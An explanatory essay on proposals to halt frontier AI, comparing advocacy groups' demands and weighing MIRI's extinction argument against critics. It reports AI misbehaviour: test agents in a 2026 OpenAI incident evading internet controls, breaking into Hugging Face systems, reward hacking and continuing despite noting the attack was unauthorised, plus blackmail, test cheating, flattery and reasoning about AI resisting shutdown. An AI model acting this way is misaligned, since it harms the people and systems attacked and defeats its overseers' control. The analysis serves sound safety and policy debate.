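# Should AI safety advocates aim for an international halt to frontier AI development, and what should they say in public?

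## What is a halt to frontier AI, and who is asking for one?

A halt to frontier AI would be an international agreement between governments to stop the training of AI systems more capable than those that already exist. Governments would enforce it until stated conditions were met. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose systems of a given time and the training runs that produce them. Supporters of a halt think AI companies may soon build systems that nobody can control. The best-known organisation calling for one is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, which usually says "shut down" rather than "halt". Many scientists, politicians and campaigners make demands that sound similar but differ from a halt, and headlines rarely distinguish between them.

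### How companies train frontier models

A frontier model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose output depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Engineers train it to predict what comes next in text and other data, using an automatic procedure that adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After an enormous number of these steps, the network can continue almost any text sensibly. Developers then reward the answers and actions they want, such as a helpful reply or a program that passes its tests, and the same kind of adjustment makes those more frequent. Andrea Miotti, who founded and runs the advocacy group ControlAI, wrote in the magazine Persuasion in June 2026 that engineers essentially grow these systems out of data, whereas older software had to be coded line by line.

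All this takes a great deal of calculation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. Campaigners also use FLOP to define which training runs are too big. PauseAI (2024), a volunteer movement, set one of its limits at 10²⁵ FLOP. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, roughly what a good AI chip of the mid-2020s manages in practice, would need about 800 years to perform that many. Ten thousand such chips would need about a month. Frontier training therefore happens in large data centres full of specialised chips, which is the main practical reason for thinking governments could stop it.

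With this method, developers can test what a model does but don't learn why it does it. Miotti cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that people understand perhaps three per cent of what happens inside the models. Alignment is the task of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend. A model that behaves well in every test may have acquired those aims, or others that happen to produce the same behaviour under test conditions, and developers can't tell which from its behaviour. If a chatbot has such a flaw, the company can usually correct it in the next version. The fear concerns superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans at practically every mental task. A superintelligent system with the wrong aims would have a reason to avoid correction, and might be good enough at planning, persuasion and breaking into computers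 to succeed.

Official bodies now describe this possibility too, as a worst case. In his February 2026 article *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Lord Hunt cited a report in which the UK's AI Security Institute warned of a "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control over advanced AI systems". Even people who follow the subject closely disagree about how likely this is. One reader who replied to MIRI's 2024 communications strategy put the chance of human extinction from AI this century below 20 per cent, and thought several MIRI staff put it above 80 per cent if there is no global pause.

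### Five demands that are easy to confuse

| Demand | What stops | For whom | For how long | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Training above a stated level | One company, one country or all | A set time, or until a condition holds | The date, or new safeguards |
| Halt | Training of more capable AI | Every country, under an enforced agreement | Open-ended | Stated conditions, above all a way to build such AI safely |
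| Prohibition of superintelligence | Work on superintelligence; other AI development stays legal | Every country, though national bans may come first | Open-ended, sometimes with a minimum term | Usually agreement that it is safe, and public consent |
| Pacing | Nothing; capabilities grow more slowly | The leading companies, or states that coordinate | As long as the parties choose | No fixed end |
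| Off switch | Nothing for now | Governments and AI companies, which prepare the means to stop | Standing capacity | Not applicable; governments use it if they decide to stop |

A pause is the most flexible of these. It can be short, a single company can do it, and training can resume afterwards much as before. It can also be conditional. Hunt reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said at Davos in early 2026 that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries also paused.

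A halt binds everyone and has no set end date. Speakers often use "halt" and "pause" interchangeably, even when they know the difference. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on MIRI's treaty work, Scher spoke of a global treaty "to pause AI development short of superintelligence", but he meant a stop that might have to last a long time, which is a halt as defined here.

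A halt is harder to distinguish from a prohibition of superintelligence. In principle, a prohibition, unlike a halt, lets companies keep training better models as long as they fall short of superintelligence. But the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, says in *Our Position on AI* (2024) that nobody can predict the capabilities of the next generation of systems before training them. If that is right, a government that wants to be sure of preventing superintelligence has to stop training runs some distance below that level, and the wider the margin, the more the prohibition resembles a halt. The draft treaty in Scher, Abecassis and Barnett's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026) aims to prevent superintelligence partly by capping the scale of training. A law that banned only the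 finished system would also be called a prohibition, but it would be much weaker. Legislators also combine the two forms. A 2026 US bill includes both pauses and prohibitions, according to the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from the Office of Senator Sanders.

Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for it in September 2026. Miotti replied in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that reaching superintelligence more slowly does nothing to reduce the danger it poses.

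MIRI uses the term "off switch" for what it calls its "less dramatic request". It wants governments and AI companies to set up in advance the international controls on computing power and the procedures they would need to stop dangerous AI development if they chose to. Setting these up would not require anyone to halt development. A government could want an off switch as insurance even if it doubts the danger, and any government that accepted a halt would need something similar to enforce it.

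### From the open letter of 2023 to the statement of 2025

The first demand to reach a wide public was for a pause. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The open letter asked for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key actor, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety protocols, subject to independent audit, while developers worked with policymakers on new regulators, the tracking of large computing clusters and liability for harm. The institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that other AI research could go on and people could keep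 using systems already on the market. The letter has 31,810 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. The institute wrote that nobody heeded the letter in its *Statement* (2026) of 8 June on Anthropic's warnings about self-improving AI.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, thought six months was far too short. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a TIME article published the same month, he called for an indefinite, worldwide end to large training runs. He wanted nuclear-armed allies to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if necessary to prevent such runs. He knew this was a large demand, and argued that it could succeed only if policymakers came to believe that their own children would die if AI development continued as usual.

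Two months later, a much larger part of the field, including company heads, signed a statement that did not call for a halt. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that studies large-scale risks from AI, released a single sentence calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Amodei among the signatories, along with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited computer scientists alive. It probably helped that chief executives could sign the sentence and still continue training new models.

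In 2024 MIRI adopted Yudkowsky's demand and made it the organisation's objective to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide "before it is too late".

The best-known wording of a prohibition on superintelligence is the 30-word *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). Its signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence to last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. The statement doesn't specify who would judge whether scientists agree, which public has to consent, or who would enforce the prohibition in the meantime.

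That openness allowed an unusual mix of people to sign. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists Bengio, Hinton and five Nobel laureates, along with Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck from the American right, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, former Joint Chiefs of Staff chairman Mike Mullen, evangelical leaders, an AI adviser to the Pope, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. The organisers included Bannon and Beck to try to reach Donald Trump's political movement, according to Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*. The institute counted 134,015 signatures in 2026. The names Hardin lists include no head of a leading AI company, unlike those on the 2023 extinction statement.

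Signing the 2025 statement is weak evidence that someone supports a halt. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, signed it and said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Some other signatories presumably want much more.

### What the organisations ask for today

ControlAI asks only for a global prohibition of superintelligence. It says it has briefed more than 100 members of the US Congress and their staff since mid-2025. It declines to support moratoriums on AI data centres because, it says, they do not address the risk of extinction. Miotti wants AI development for defence, science and economic competitiveness to continue. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* proposes to Canadian legislators that Canada negotiate an international "trust but verify" regime to enforce the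 ban. Miotti and the Future of Life Institute define superintelligence differently, which affects how long a ban would last. The institute defines it by capability alone, so scientists could one day declare a superintelligent system safe. Miotti describes swarms of autonomous systems "which no human can control". A system that people could control would fall outside his definition, so the ban would never need to be lifted.

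The Future of Life Institute's standing position goes further than the statement it organised. Since 2024 it has supported a pause on frontier training runs until adequate oversight, safety and regulatory mechanisms exist. It also wants a moratorium on superintelligence for at least 15 years, to end only once developers can offer safety guarantees in proportion to the risk and global deliberation has produced consent. In *Statement*, a response to the September 2026 debates at the United Nations, its president, Anthony Aguirre (2026), welcomed pacing but asked every country for stronger measures. He called for licences before development and again before release, criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm, the exclusion of companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements, and a halt to the most dangerous capabilities. Among those capabilities he singled out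 recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The licensing requirement may be the most far-reaching of these measures, because it would work as a halt if companies had to guarantee before development that their systems would stay under control and none could do so.

Despite its name, PauseAI wants a halt. In its *Theory of Change*, it sets out to "globally halt frontier AI development" until people know how to carry it out safely and democracies control it. PauseAI prefers a treaty, but sees a second route through the chip supply chain, because the whole industry would come to a standstill if Nvidia, the chip manufacturer TSMC or the machine maker ASML stopped. Under its more detailed proposal of October 2024, an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would have to approve large training runs. The restrictions would cover general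 systems with more than 10¹² parameters, more than 10²⁵ FLOP of training, or capabilities that developers expect to exceed GPT-4's. Narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer, would be exempt. The GPT-4 threshold is out of date, because companies have long since trained and sold stronger models. The condition for ending the halt has held up better. PauseAI accepts that alignment may be unsolvable, and says that in that case nobody should ever train such systems.

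In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, PauseAI leaders da Rui and Fournes describe a halt as a means of preventing catastrophe and say they would back a better one if it emerged. They keep to this single demand because, they argue, a movement cannot rally behind "a carefully hedged portfolio of policy options". They speak for the international organisation, which has groups in more than 15 countries. PauseAI US is a separate organisation with its own leadership and approach.

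MIRI makes the most sweeping demand of the four. It calls for the world "to stop AI development altogether" until someone has solved the alignment problem. Taken literally, that would cover far more than the frontier systems in MIRI's 2024 objective, and more than the treaty its own staff have drafted. That draft, by Scher and colleagues, limits the scale of training and forbids research that leads toward superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify. It is probably the better guide to what MIRI wants governments to sign.

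Yudkowsky and two co-founders set up MIRI in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, but within a few years he concluded that aligning such a system with human values would be a separate problem. MIRI wrote in a footnote to its 2024 strategy that never building smarter-than-human systems "would be tragic", and that it still wants humanity to build them once people know how to do so safely. This view is closer to that of the AI companies than to that of some signatories of the October 2025 statement, such as the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who called superintelligence "completely unnecessary".

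## Why do some conclude that nothing less than a worldwide halt is enough?

MIRI asks for a worldwide halt because it thinks milder measures would fail. It wrote in its 2024 communications strategy that "nothing less than this" would prevent misaligned superintelligence from destroying humanity. MIRI's 2025 essay *The Problem* sets out the reasons. That September, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, made the same case to general readers and called for an immediate halt to the development of superintelligence.

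The argument has five premises:

1. AI companies are trying to build superintelligence and may succeed soon.
2. Present training methods do not let developers choose the aims of such a system.
3. A superintelligence with other aims would overpower people, and would probably kill them.
4. One such system is enough, whoever builds it and wherever they build it.
5. Ordinary legislation will pass through so many compromises that it ends up too weak to prevent this.

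The first three claims support caution. If companies are building something that could overpower people, and can't choose what it aims at, somebody should slow them down or stop them. But every country has to act only if one system built anywhere could overpower people everywhere, because a country that stopped alone would then still be at risk from those that continued. Even a worldwide agreement could require less than a halt, such as strict licensing. To show that only a halt is enough, MIRI needs its claim about legislation and a stronger version of its claim about training, namely that developers won't learn to choose a superintelligence's aims in time if development continues.

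MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction at upward of 90 per cent unless governments respond aggressively and soon. Suppose extinction requires that someone builds a superintelligence, that its aims are wrong, and that it overpowers humanity. To reach 90 per cent overall, each step has to be about 97 per cent likely, given the ones before it. Someone who gave each step 80 per cent would arrive at about 51 per cent. That is still an enormous risk, and how much risk would justify a halt depends on how much harm the halt would do. But that person has much more reason than MIRI to look for measures that would reduce the risk without a worldwide halt.

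### How training could lead to extinction

Few people in this debate dispute that companies are trying to build superintelligence. In 2025 MIRI would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and said it would be moderately surprised if such AI were still two decades away. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote in November 2026 that "superintelligence is arriving" and warned that people could lose control of it.

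It is less obvious why an AI system would have goals at all. MIRI says a system has a goal if it keeps steering towards a particular outcome despite obstacles, whether or not it has desires or feelings. For example, if an opponent blocks one of the chess program Stockfish's plans, it switches to another and keeps playing to win. MIRI argues that any system able to finish long, complicated projects in an unpredictable world must persist in the same way. Companies that want AI to run such projects therefore want goal-directed systems, whether or not they think of it that way.

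Whatever its goal, a system is more likely to reach it if it keeps running, if nobody changes the goal, and if it controls more resources. A capable enough system would therefore resist shutdown and correction, as MIRI fears, even without a survival instinct.

This would be harmless if developers could give the system the right goal, but MIRI sees two obstacles. Outer alignment is the problem of choosing a goal that stays safe when a very capable system pursues it to the limit. Inner alignment is the problem of getting any particular goal into the system. MIRI considers inner alignment the more basic problem, because training rewards behaviour and doesn't set goals directly. Its main analogy is evolution. Natural selection favoured leaving descendants, but it produced people who like sugar and fat. Those tastes were a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. MIRI expects training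 to produce similar stand-ins for the intended goal, which lead to the intended behaviour in familiar conditions but stop doing so once the system is much more capable.

On this view, tests wouldn't prove that a system is safe, because a system with no real chance of taking over could behave well until it had one. MIRI says the first serious failure with a superintelligence could leave no chance to recover.

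MIRI thinks aligning a superintelligence could take several generations of researchers, and it doubts that a well-funded crash programme would help. It says too few people can tell a real solution from one that only sounds plausible, and many others would have reasons to oversell their favourite proposal. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it had no solution for controlling a superintelligent system. Ten months later, it disbanded the team it had formed to find one.

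To explain how an AI could overpower people, MIRI compares it to, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock and think ten thousand times as fast as humans. They would do roughly two centuries of thinking every week. MIRI concedes that experiments would slow them down, but expects them to plan carefully and need few tests. In this account, the AI wouldn't have to hate people to overpower them, just as builders don't hate the crabgrass on a construction site. Some optimists reply that people would still be useful as trading partners, as weaker economies are to stronger ones. MIRI answers that once cars made horses unnecessary, people didn't keep trading with them.

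If all this is right, it doesn't matter who wins the race to superintelligence, because neither a democracy nor a dictatorship could direct the system it built. MIRI concludes that oversight in the US and a few close allies "will not suffice".

Early in *The Problem*, MIRI says extinction is the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's understanding and methods. Later it drops that condition and says that if anyone builds it, everyone dies. *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds the same shift in the book. The reviewer is sympathetic to the qualified claim but objects to treating the two as one. The qualified claim supports a halt until methods improve, but it is also consistent with the view that methods could improve while development continues more slowly.

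### Why not some other policy?

Someone could accept the danger and still prefer a different remedy. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI's Technical Governance Team, compares four courses that governments could take. It rates each course on four kinds of catastrophe, including "lock-in", which means a lasting bad order such as a stable global dictatorship.

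| Course | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light regulation | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Deterrence by sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |
| Off switch, then halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |

Under light regulation, which is roughly the present arrangement, private companies race each other, can't protect their models from foreign intelligence services, and sometimes release them for anyone to use. Barnett and Scher expect such models to help people make biological weapons. They doubt better defences would solve this, because some weapons are much easier to build than to defend against. They also think the arrangement is unstable, since governments will step in once AI matters enough to their armies and economies.

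In a US national project, the government would take over AI development, build superintelligence first, and use that advantage to stop everyone else from building it. The plan has prominent supporters, but Barnett and Scher think it could fail in too many ways. The US would have to stay ahead, prevent theft, avoid a war with China, which could see what was coming, and keep the project's own leaders from seizing power. It would also have to align the system while racing to finish first, which they say would take a miracle.

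Under deterrence by sabotage, proposed in 2025, great powers threaten to disrupt each other's AI projects so that nobody gets far. This works only as long as each side can see the other's progress and interfere before the other gains a decisive lead. Security must also be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough for a rival state to monitor and sabotage the project. Barnett and Scher think that providing this much visibility might take so much cooperation that the result would resemble an off switch.

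That leaves the off switch and the halt. Barnett and Scher admit that governments currently lack the will for a halt, so their main request for now is the off switch. They also accept that the US could pause alone for a while, if its lead were large enough, and use the time to negotiate. So they think policy must eventually reach a worldwide halt, but they accept smaller steps first.

The comparison favors the halt because the halt seems to be rated as if governments had already agreed on it and could enforce it, whereas the ratings for the other courses include the ways they could go wrong. Barnett and Scher list "difficult to implement" and "not a complete strategy" among the halt's drawbacks, but its risk ratings reflect neither. If half the world ignored the halt, its risks would presumably be much closer to those in the first row.

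Barnett and Scher acknowledge that the comparison also assumes that a long halt is politically and technically possible, that AI will go from about human level to far beyond it in less than a decade, and that alignment is hard. The last assumption probably matters most. If alignment turned out to be easy, the national project's rating for loss of control would fall sharply. Its ratings for war and lock-in would stay high, so Barnett and Scher could still object to it, but their objection would be about the balance of power rather than extinction.

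### Could anything show that MIRI is wrong?

Matthew Barnett, the reader who put the risk of extinction below 20 per cent when MIRI put it at 80 or more, later co-founded the AI start-up Mechanize. He is not MIRI's Peter Barnett. His reply to MIRI's 2024 strategy is still one of the clearest arguments against it.

His first complaint is that MIRI argues informally, using analogies and metaphors instead of a model that people could check against data. This makes it hard to say exactly where he disagrees. Closing down a whole field because of such arguments seems premature to him.

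He also thinks MIRI's scenario depends on several strong claims all being true. AI has to arrive as a single agent with long-term values of its own, which it can hide from everyone, rather than as a collection of tools spread through the economy. This agent has to improve itself very quickly until almost nothing can stop it. And its values have to be almost unrelated to those its developers tried to instil. He argues that anyone confident in all this should be able to make some unusual prediction about the years before the disaster, so that others can test the theory. He knew of no major prediction by MIRI that events had confirmed in twenty years. He starts from a low estimate of the chance of extinction, based on the record of past technologies, and purely theoretical arguments don't move him far from it. He also expects AI to be very good for people now alive, which makes him more reluctant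 to stop it.

Yudkowsky replies to such complaints that endpoints can be easier to predict than the path to them. Other readers gave the example of a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute. Nobody can say when it will decay, but it will almost certainly do so within an hour. Similarly, they said, nobody can predict Stockfish's moves, but it will beat you. Barnett replied that physics and chemistry have well-tested theories about where things end up, and that he had seen nothing comparable for AI. He also thought the chess example assumed too much, because it treats humans and AI as two players in a contest that only one can win, and leaves open whether "winning" means gaining more resources or killing everyone. Another commenter took a position in between, pointing out that an astronomer who predicts that an asteroid will hit the Earth can't tell you its colour, but can tell you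 where it will appear in the sky next month.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who describes his views as similar to MIRI's but less extreme, gave the most careful reply. He argued that falsifiability is a relation between two theories. If MIRI's theory and an optimistic one predict the same observations until it is too late, those observations can't refute either theory, so it is a mistake to call only MIRI's unfalsifiable. Barnett may still prefer the optimistic theory because he finds it more plausible to begin with, but the lack of a test is not evidence for it. Kokotajlo would use falsifiability to judge people, by whether they avoid specific predictions on purpose, as fortune-tellers do. He doesn't think MIRI does this, and he rates it better in this respect than the average intellectual, though he thinks he and Barnett both have more concrete forecasting records than Yudkowsky. He put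 the chance of literal extinction below 50 per cent and the chance of something comparably bad above 50 per cent.

Kokotajlo is right about the logic, but his point is also a problem for MIRI. Moving a reasonable person from a probability of 20 per cent (odds of 1 to 4) to 80 per cent (4 to 1) takes evidence that is 16 times as likely if MIRI is right as if Barnett is. Four independent observations, each twice as likely on MIRI's view, would be enough. If the two theories predict the same things until disaster, no such observations will come before then, and MIRI's confidence has to rest on argument alone. One commenter added that if events had made MIRI more confident, different events could have made it less confident, so its theory was testable all along. MIRI's supporters can correctly answer that people also learn by reasoning, as mathematicians do. But mathematicians can check each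 other's proofs, and MIRI's argument is not yet in a form that Barnett could check in the same way.

### What today's models can tell us

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, applied these objections to the book. All three co-founded Mechanize, which first published the essay on its website, and they begin by acknowledging that critics say their work will destroy the world. A halt would presumably hurt their business, which is worth keeping in mind but doesn't make their arguments wrong.

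Barnett and colleagues' best argument is that training is closer to upbringing than to evolution. Natural selection can only change genes, which contain nothing of what an animal learns during its life, whereas training directly changes every parameter in the network. A child raised in a culture where everyone thinks it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably think so too. MIRI's *The Problem* partly anticipates this argument, granting that deep learning is much less random than natural selection but holding that both settle on the first simple solution that works well enough. Neither analogy proves much about superintelligence, but the upbringing analogy does weaken the book's claim that an AI's mature preferences are "vanishingly unlikely" to match ours however developers train it.

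In an online appendix to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares offer real-world evidence of six kinds of bad behaviour by existing models, including blackmail in a test scenario, cheating on programming tasks and excessive flattery of users. Barnett and colleagues reply that all of this is recognisably human and rare, and that millions of people use AI every day without catching it plotting to kill everyone. A commenter on their essay objected that a selfish human who became superintelligent would also be dangerous, so the book's argument doesn't depend on AI having alien aims.

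Finally, they reject the idea that developers get only one try. There is a wide range between a system that can't resist control at all and one that can defeat humanity. They place Microsoft somewhere in the middle, since nobody can just switch the company off, but it can't take over the world. They argue that as AI systems pass through that range, developers will see problems and correct them, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

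Clara Collier, who worries about superintelligence herself, makes a related criticism in *More Was Possible*, her 2025 review of the book in the magazine Asterisk. In her view, the claim that humanity gets only one try depends on a fast takeoff, meaning a sudden jump from below human ability to far above it. If AI improves gradually, researchers can learn from each generation. The book gives fast takeoff two sentences in its introduction and never defends it. Yudkowsky once expected AI to go almost instantly from the level of a village idiot to Einstein's, but it has spent years in between. He told Collier that his arguments don't depend on fast takeoff. She doesn't believe him, and it is hard to conclude that extinction is nearly certain without assuming a fast takeoff.

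Collier also thinks the book uses evidence selectively. The book stresses that companies grow AI systems without designing them in detail, and treats this as a reason to expect strange values. But Yudkowsky had already reached that conclusion by 2006, when he assumed that programmers would write AI by hand, so the way AI is built can't be much of a reason for it.

She adds that the disagreement affects policy. The book proposes a ban on owning more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring, while frontier training runs use tens of thousands. A limit that low makes sense if a single system could improve itself quickly on very little hardware. If AI improves more gradually, the limit would wreck valuable work, and perhaps the world economy, for much less benefit.

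### The Hugging Face break-in

An incident in July 2026 gave this dispute a real example. OpenAI was testing several models on difficult cybersecurity tasks, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. The tests used agents, which are copies of a model that carry out tasks on their own. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into some of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

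Three outside researchers representing METR and Redwood Research then spent a total of six days at OpenAI to form their own view (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Both organisations study risks from advanced AI. In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reported that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board in the week of the attack. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

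OpenAI says the main cause was reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way its developers did not intend. The agents were looking for answers to their test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents rarely gave up, even when a task looked impossible. Some noted in their written reasoning that attacking another company was arguably unauthorised, but continued anyway. Many already had the right answer and kept going because they wrongly inferred that the scoring program would require more. OpenAI later reviewed the training that had contributed to the main model and found that this kind of cheating had become more frequent over time and that the training had reinforced it.

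For present systems, this is good evidence that developers can't reliably choose what a model aims at. OpenAI concluded that the break-in was a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, disagreed with people who called the models "rogue". She blamed faulty reward functions in systems doing a task OpenAI had given them, according to Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*. She may well be right about the cause, but a company that sets a faulty reward and gets a break-in has still failed to choose its system's aims. Her explanation therefore weakens the claim that the models rebelled more than it weakens MIRI's premise.

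The incident does less to settle the argument between MIRI and Matthew Barnett. MIRI had written in 2025 that AI would become more tenacious as it got better at long tasks, and these agents were extremely tenacious. Barnett and colleagues had named reward hacking as one of the most plausible future risks, because existing models already did it. So both sides can say they expected something of the kind. Suppose the break-in was twice as likely on MIRI's view as on Barnett's, which may be generous to MIRI. Someone who gave MIRI's view a 20 per cent chance should then raise that to about 33 per cent, well short of 80.

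Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, thinks the incident followed nearly the same course as a takeover attempt would. Paul Christiano helped invent a key technique for training chatbots and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he speaks only for himself. In his view, the main differences were that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take full control. July's events therefore leave open the part of MIRI's argument about a superintelligence's aims, including whether it would try to take over.

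The agents also did not overpower anyone for long. They got in each other's way, and much of their effort could not have raised their scores. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and staff began stopping the test runs the same day.

OpenAI got more than one try, as Collier and Barnett would expect, but it wasted the first. One of its teams had noticed both the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the staff who handled a related security problem in early July didn't grasp the significance of either. They rebuilt the affected system, and agents had a new board by 8 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists this among several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. The next repair may not go better. Christiano says that models punished for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, which is close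 to what MIRI predicted. METR wants independent investigators to establish whether a developer's fixes address the root causes of such behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. One of the three investigators, writing personally in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last.

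Developers' own ratings of their models don't show what a model is aiming at, because they mostly measure what it can do. On Anthropic's scale, as MIRI describes it, one threshold for the level called ASL-4 is that a model can clearly copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown indefinitely. Amodei once guessed that AI would reach that level between 2025 and 2028. The July agents gathered a good deal of access, but OpenAI stopped them when it decided to, so on this evidence they would fall short. A model that passed would be more dangerous, but its aims would still be unknown, and developers have mostly offered guesses on that question. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on aligning superintelligence, said in 2023 that the chance of an extinction-level catastrophe was probably between 10 and 90 per cent, a range that covers nearly the whole distance between Matthew Barnett's view and MIRI's.

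### Does the whole world have to stop?

People in the industry now widely agree that one company can't solve the problem by stopping. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter saying that each company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates in *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* that removing any one company would slow AI by less than 10 per cent, and thinks its staff and computing power would probably move to a rival.

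This supports coordination among frontier developers, which is most of what MIRI needs to argue that a halt must be worldwide. But the signatories only asked the US government to support international work on tools for pacing AI, and did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

MIRI's prediction about weak legislation also has some support. A Democrat and a Republican in Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act in the same month. It covers safety frameworks and incident reports, and would create an emergency power to shut systems down. In *AI #179 Part 2*, Mowshowitz, who had not yet studied the bill in full, points out that much of it isn't very binding. It sets no limit on catastrophic risk, permanently overrides state laws, and leaves enforcement to a single official who might choose not to act. The bill is weak where MIRI would want it strong, but its sponsors wrote it that way, so it isn't an example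 of compromise weakening a stronger law. And the emergency power, if it survives, would be a national part of the off switch MIRI has asked for.

Christiano takes the danger about as seriously as MIRI does but doesn't conclude that only a worldwide halt is enough. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can, and considers the risk exceptionally high even with realistic policies. He would probably slow development now and use the time to build the security and governance that would let governments and companies slow it much more later. MIRI would consider that too little because it doesn't expect researchers to solve alignment while development continues, even slowly.

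## Why put policy and public communication ahead of alignment research?

MIRI expects little from alignment research partly because of its own attempts at it. From 2013 it worked mainly on the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems, and in 2017 it began new projects that involved much more programming. Soares, then its executive director, hoped to find a way to build AI that people could align, without the automatic parameter adjustment behind today's models. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), he wrote that the effort had "largely failed". He wasn't sure whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong.

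Soares still had some hope for the theory. But he argued that alignment researchers had a deadline, because somebody might build dangerous AI before they finished, and that it made sense to drop work that was too slow to meet it. In 2020 he wanted to replace that work with faster research. MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better plan, and in 2023 it settled on one that was mostly political.

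### What changed in 2023

MIRI had lost more of its hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, but it had gained some hope that governments might act. The language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were better than some of its staff had expected, which suggested that dangerous AI might need few further discoveries. But the public and policymakers also took the risk of extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected. Yudkowsky's TIME article was the magazine's most visited page for a week. US Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened a Senate forum on AI by asking the guests how likely they thought AI was to lead to doomsday.

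One of those guests was MIRI's new chief executive, who set out the new priorities in early 2024 (Malo Bourgon, *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*). Policy came first, aimed at an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Communication came second, mainly to support the policy work. Research came third, and MIRI had become more pessimistic that technical work would succeed unless policy gave the field more time.

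Bourgon wrote that policy efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to succeed. To refute MIRI, a critic therefore has to show both that a halt is improbable and that the same people would have better odds doing something else. Still, the evidence for MIRI's new hope was thin. Web traffic and a senator's question show that people were paying attention, but they don't show that governments were close to signing a treaty.

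### Where the money goes

The new strategy hardly changed MIRI's spending. MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2024, and expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025. For 2026, it projected a budget of about $8 million, made up of $3.2 million for outreach, $2.6 million for operations and $2.3 million for research. The research figure includes most of MIRI's governance work, such as drafting a treaty and studying how to monitor chips, as well as the small amount of alignment research it still does in-house.

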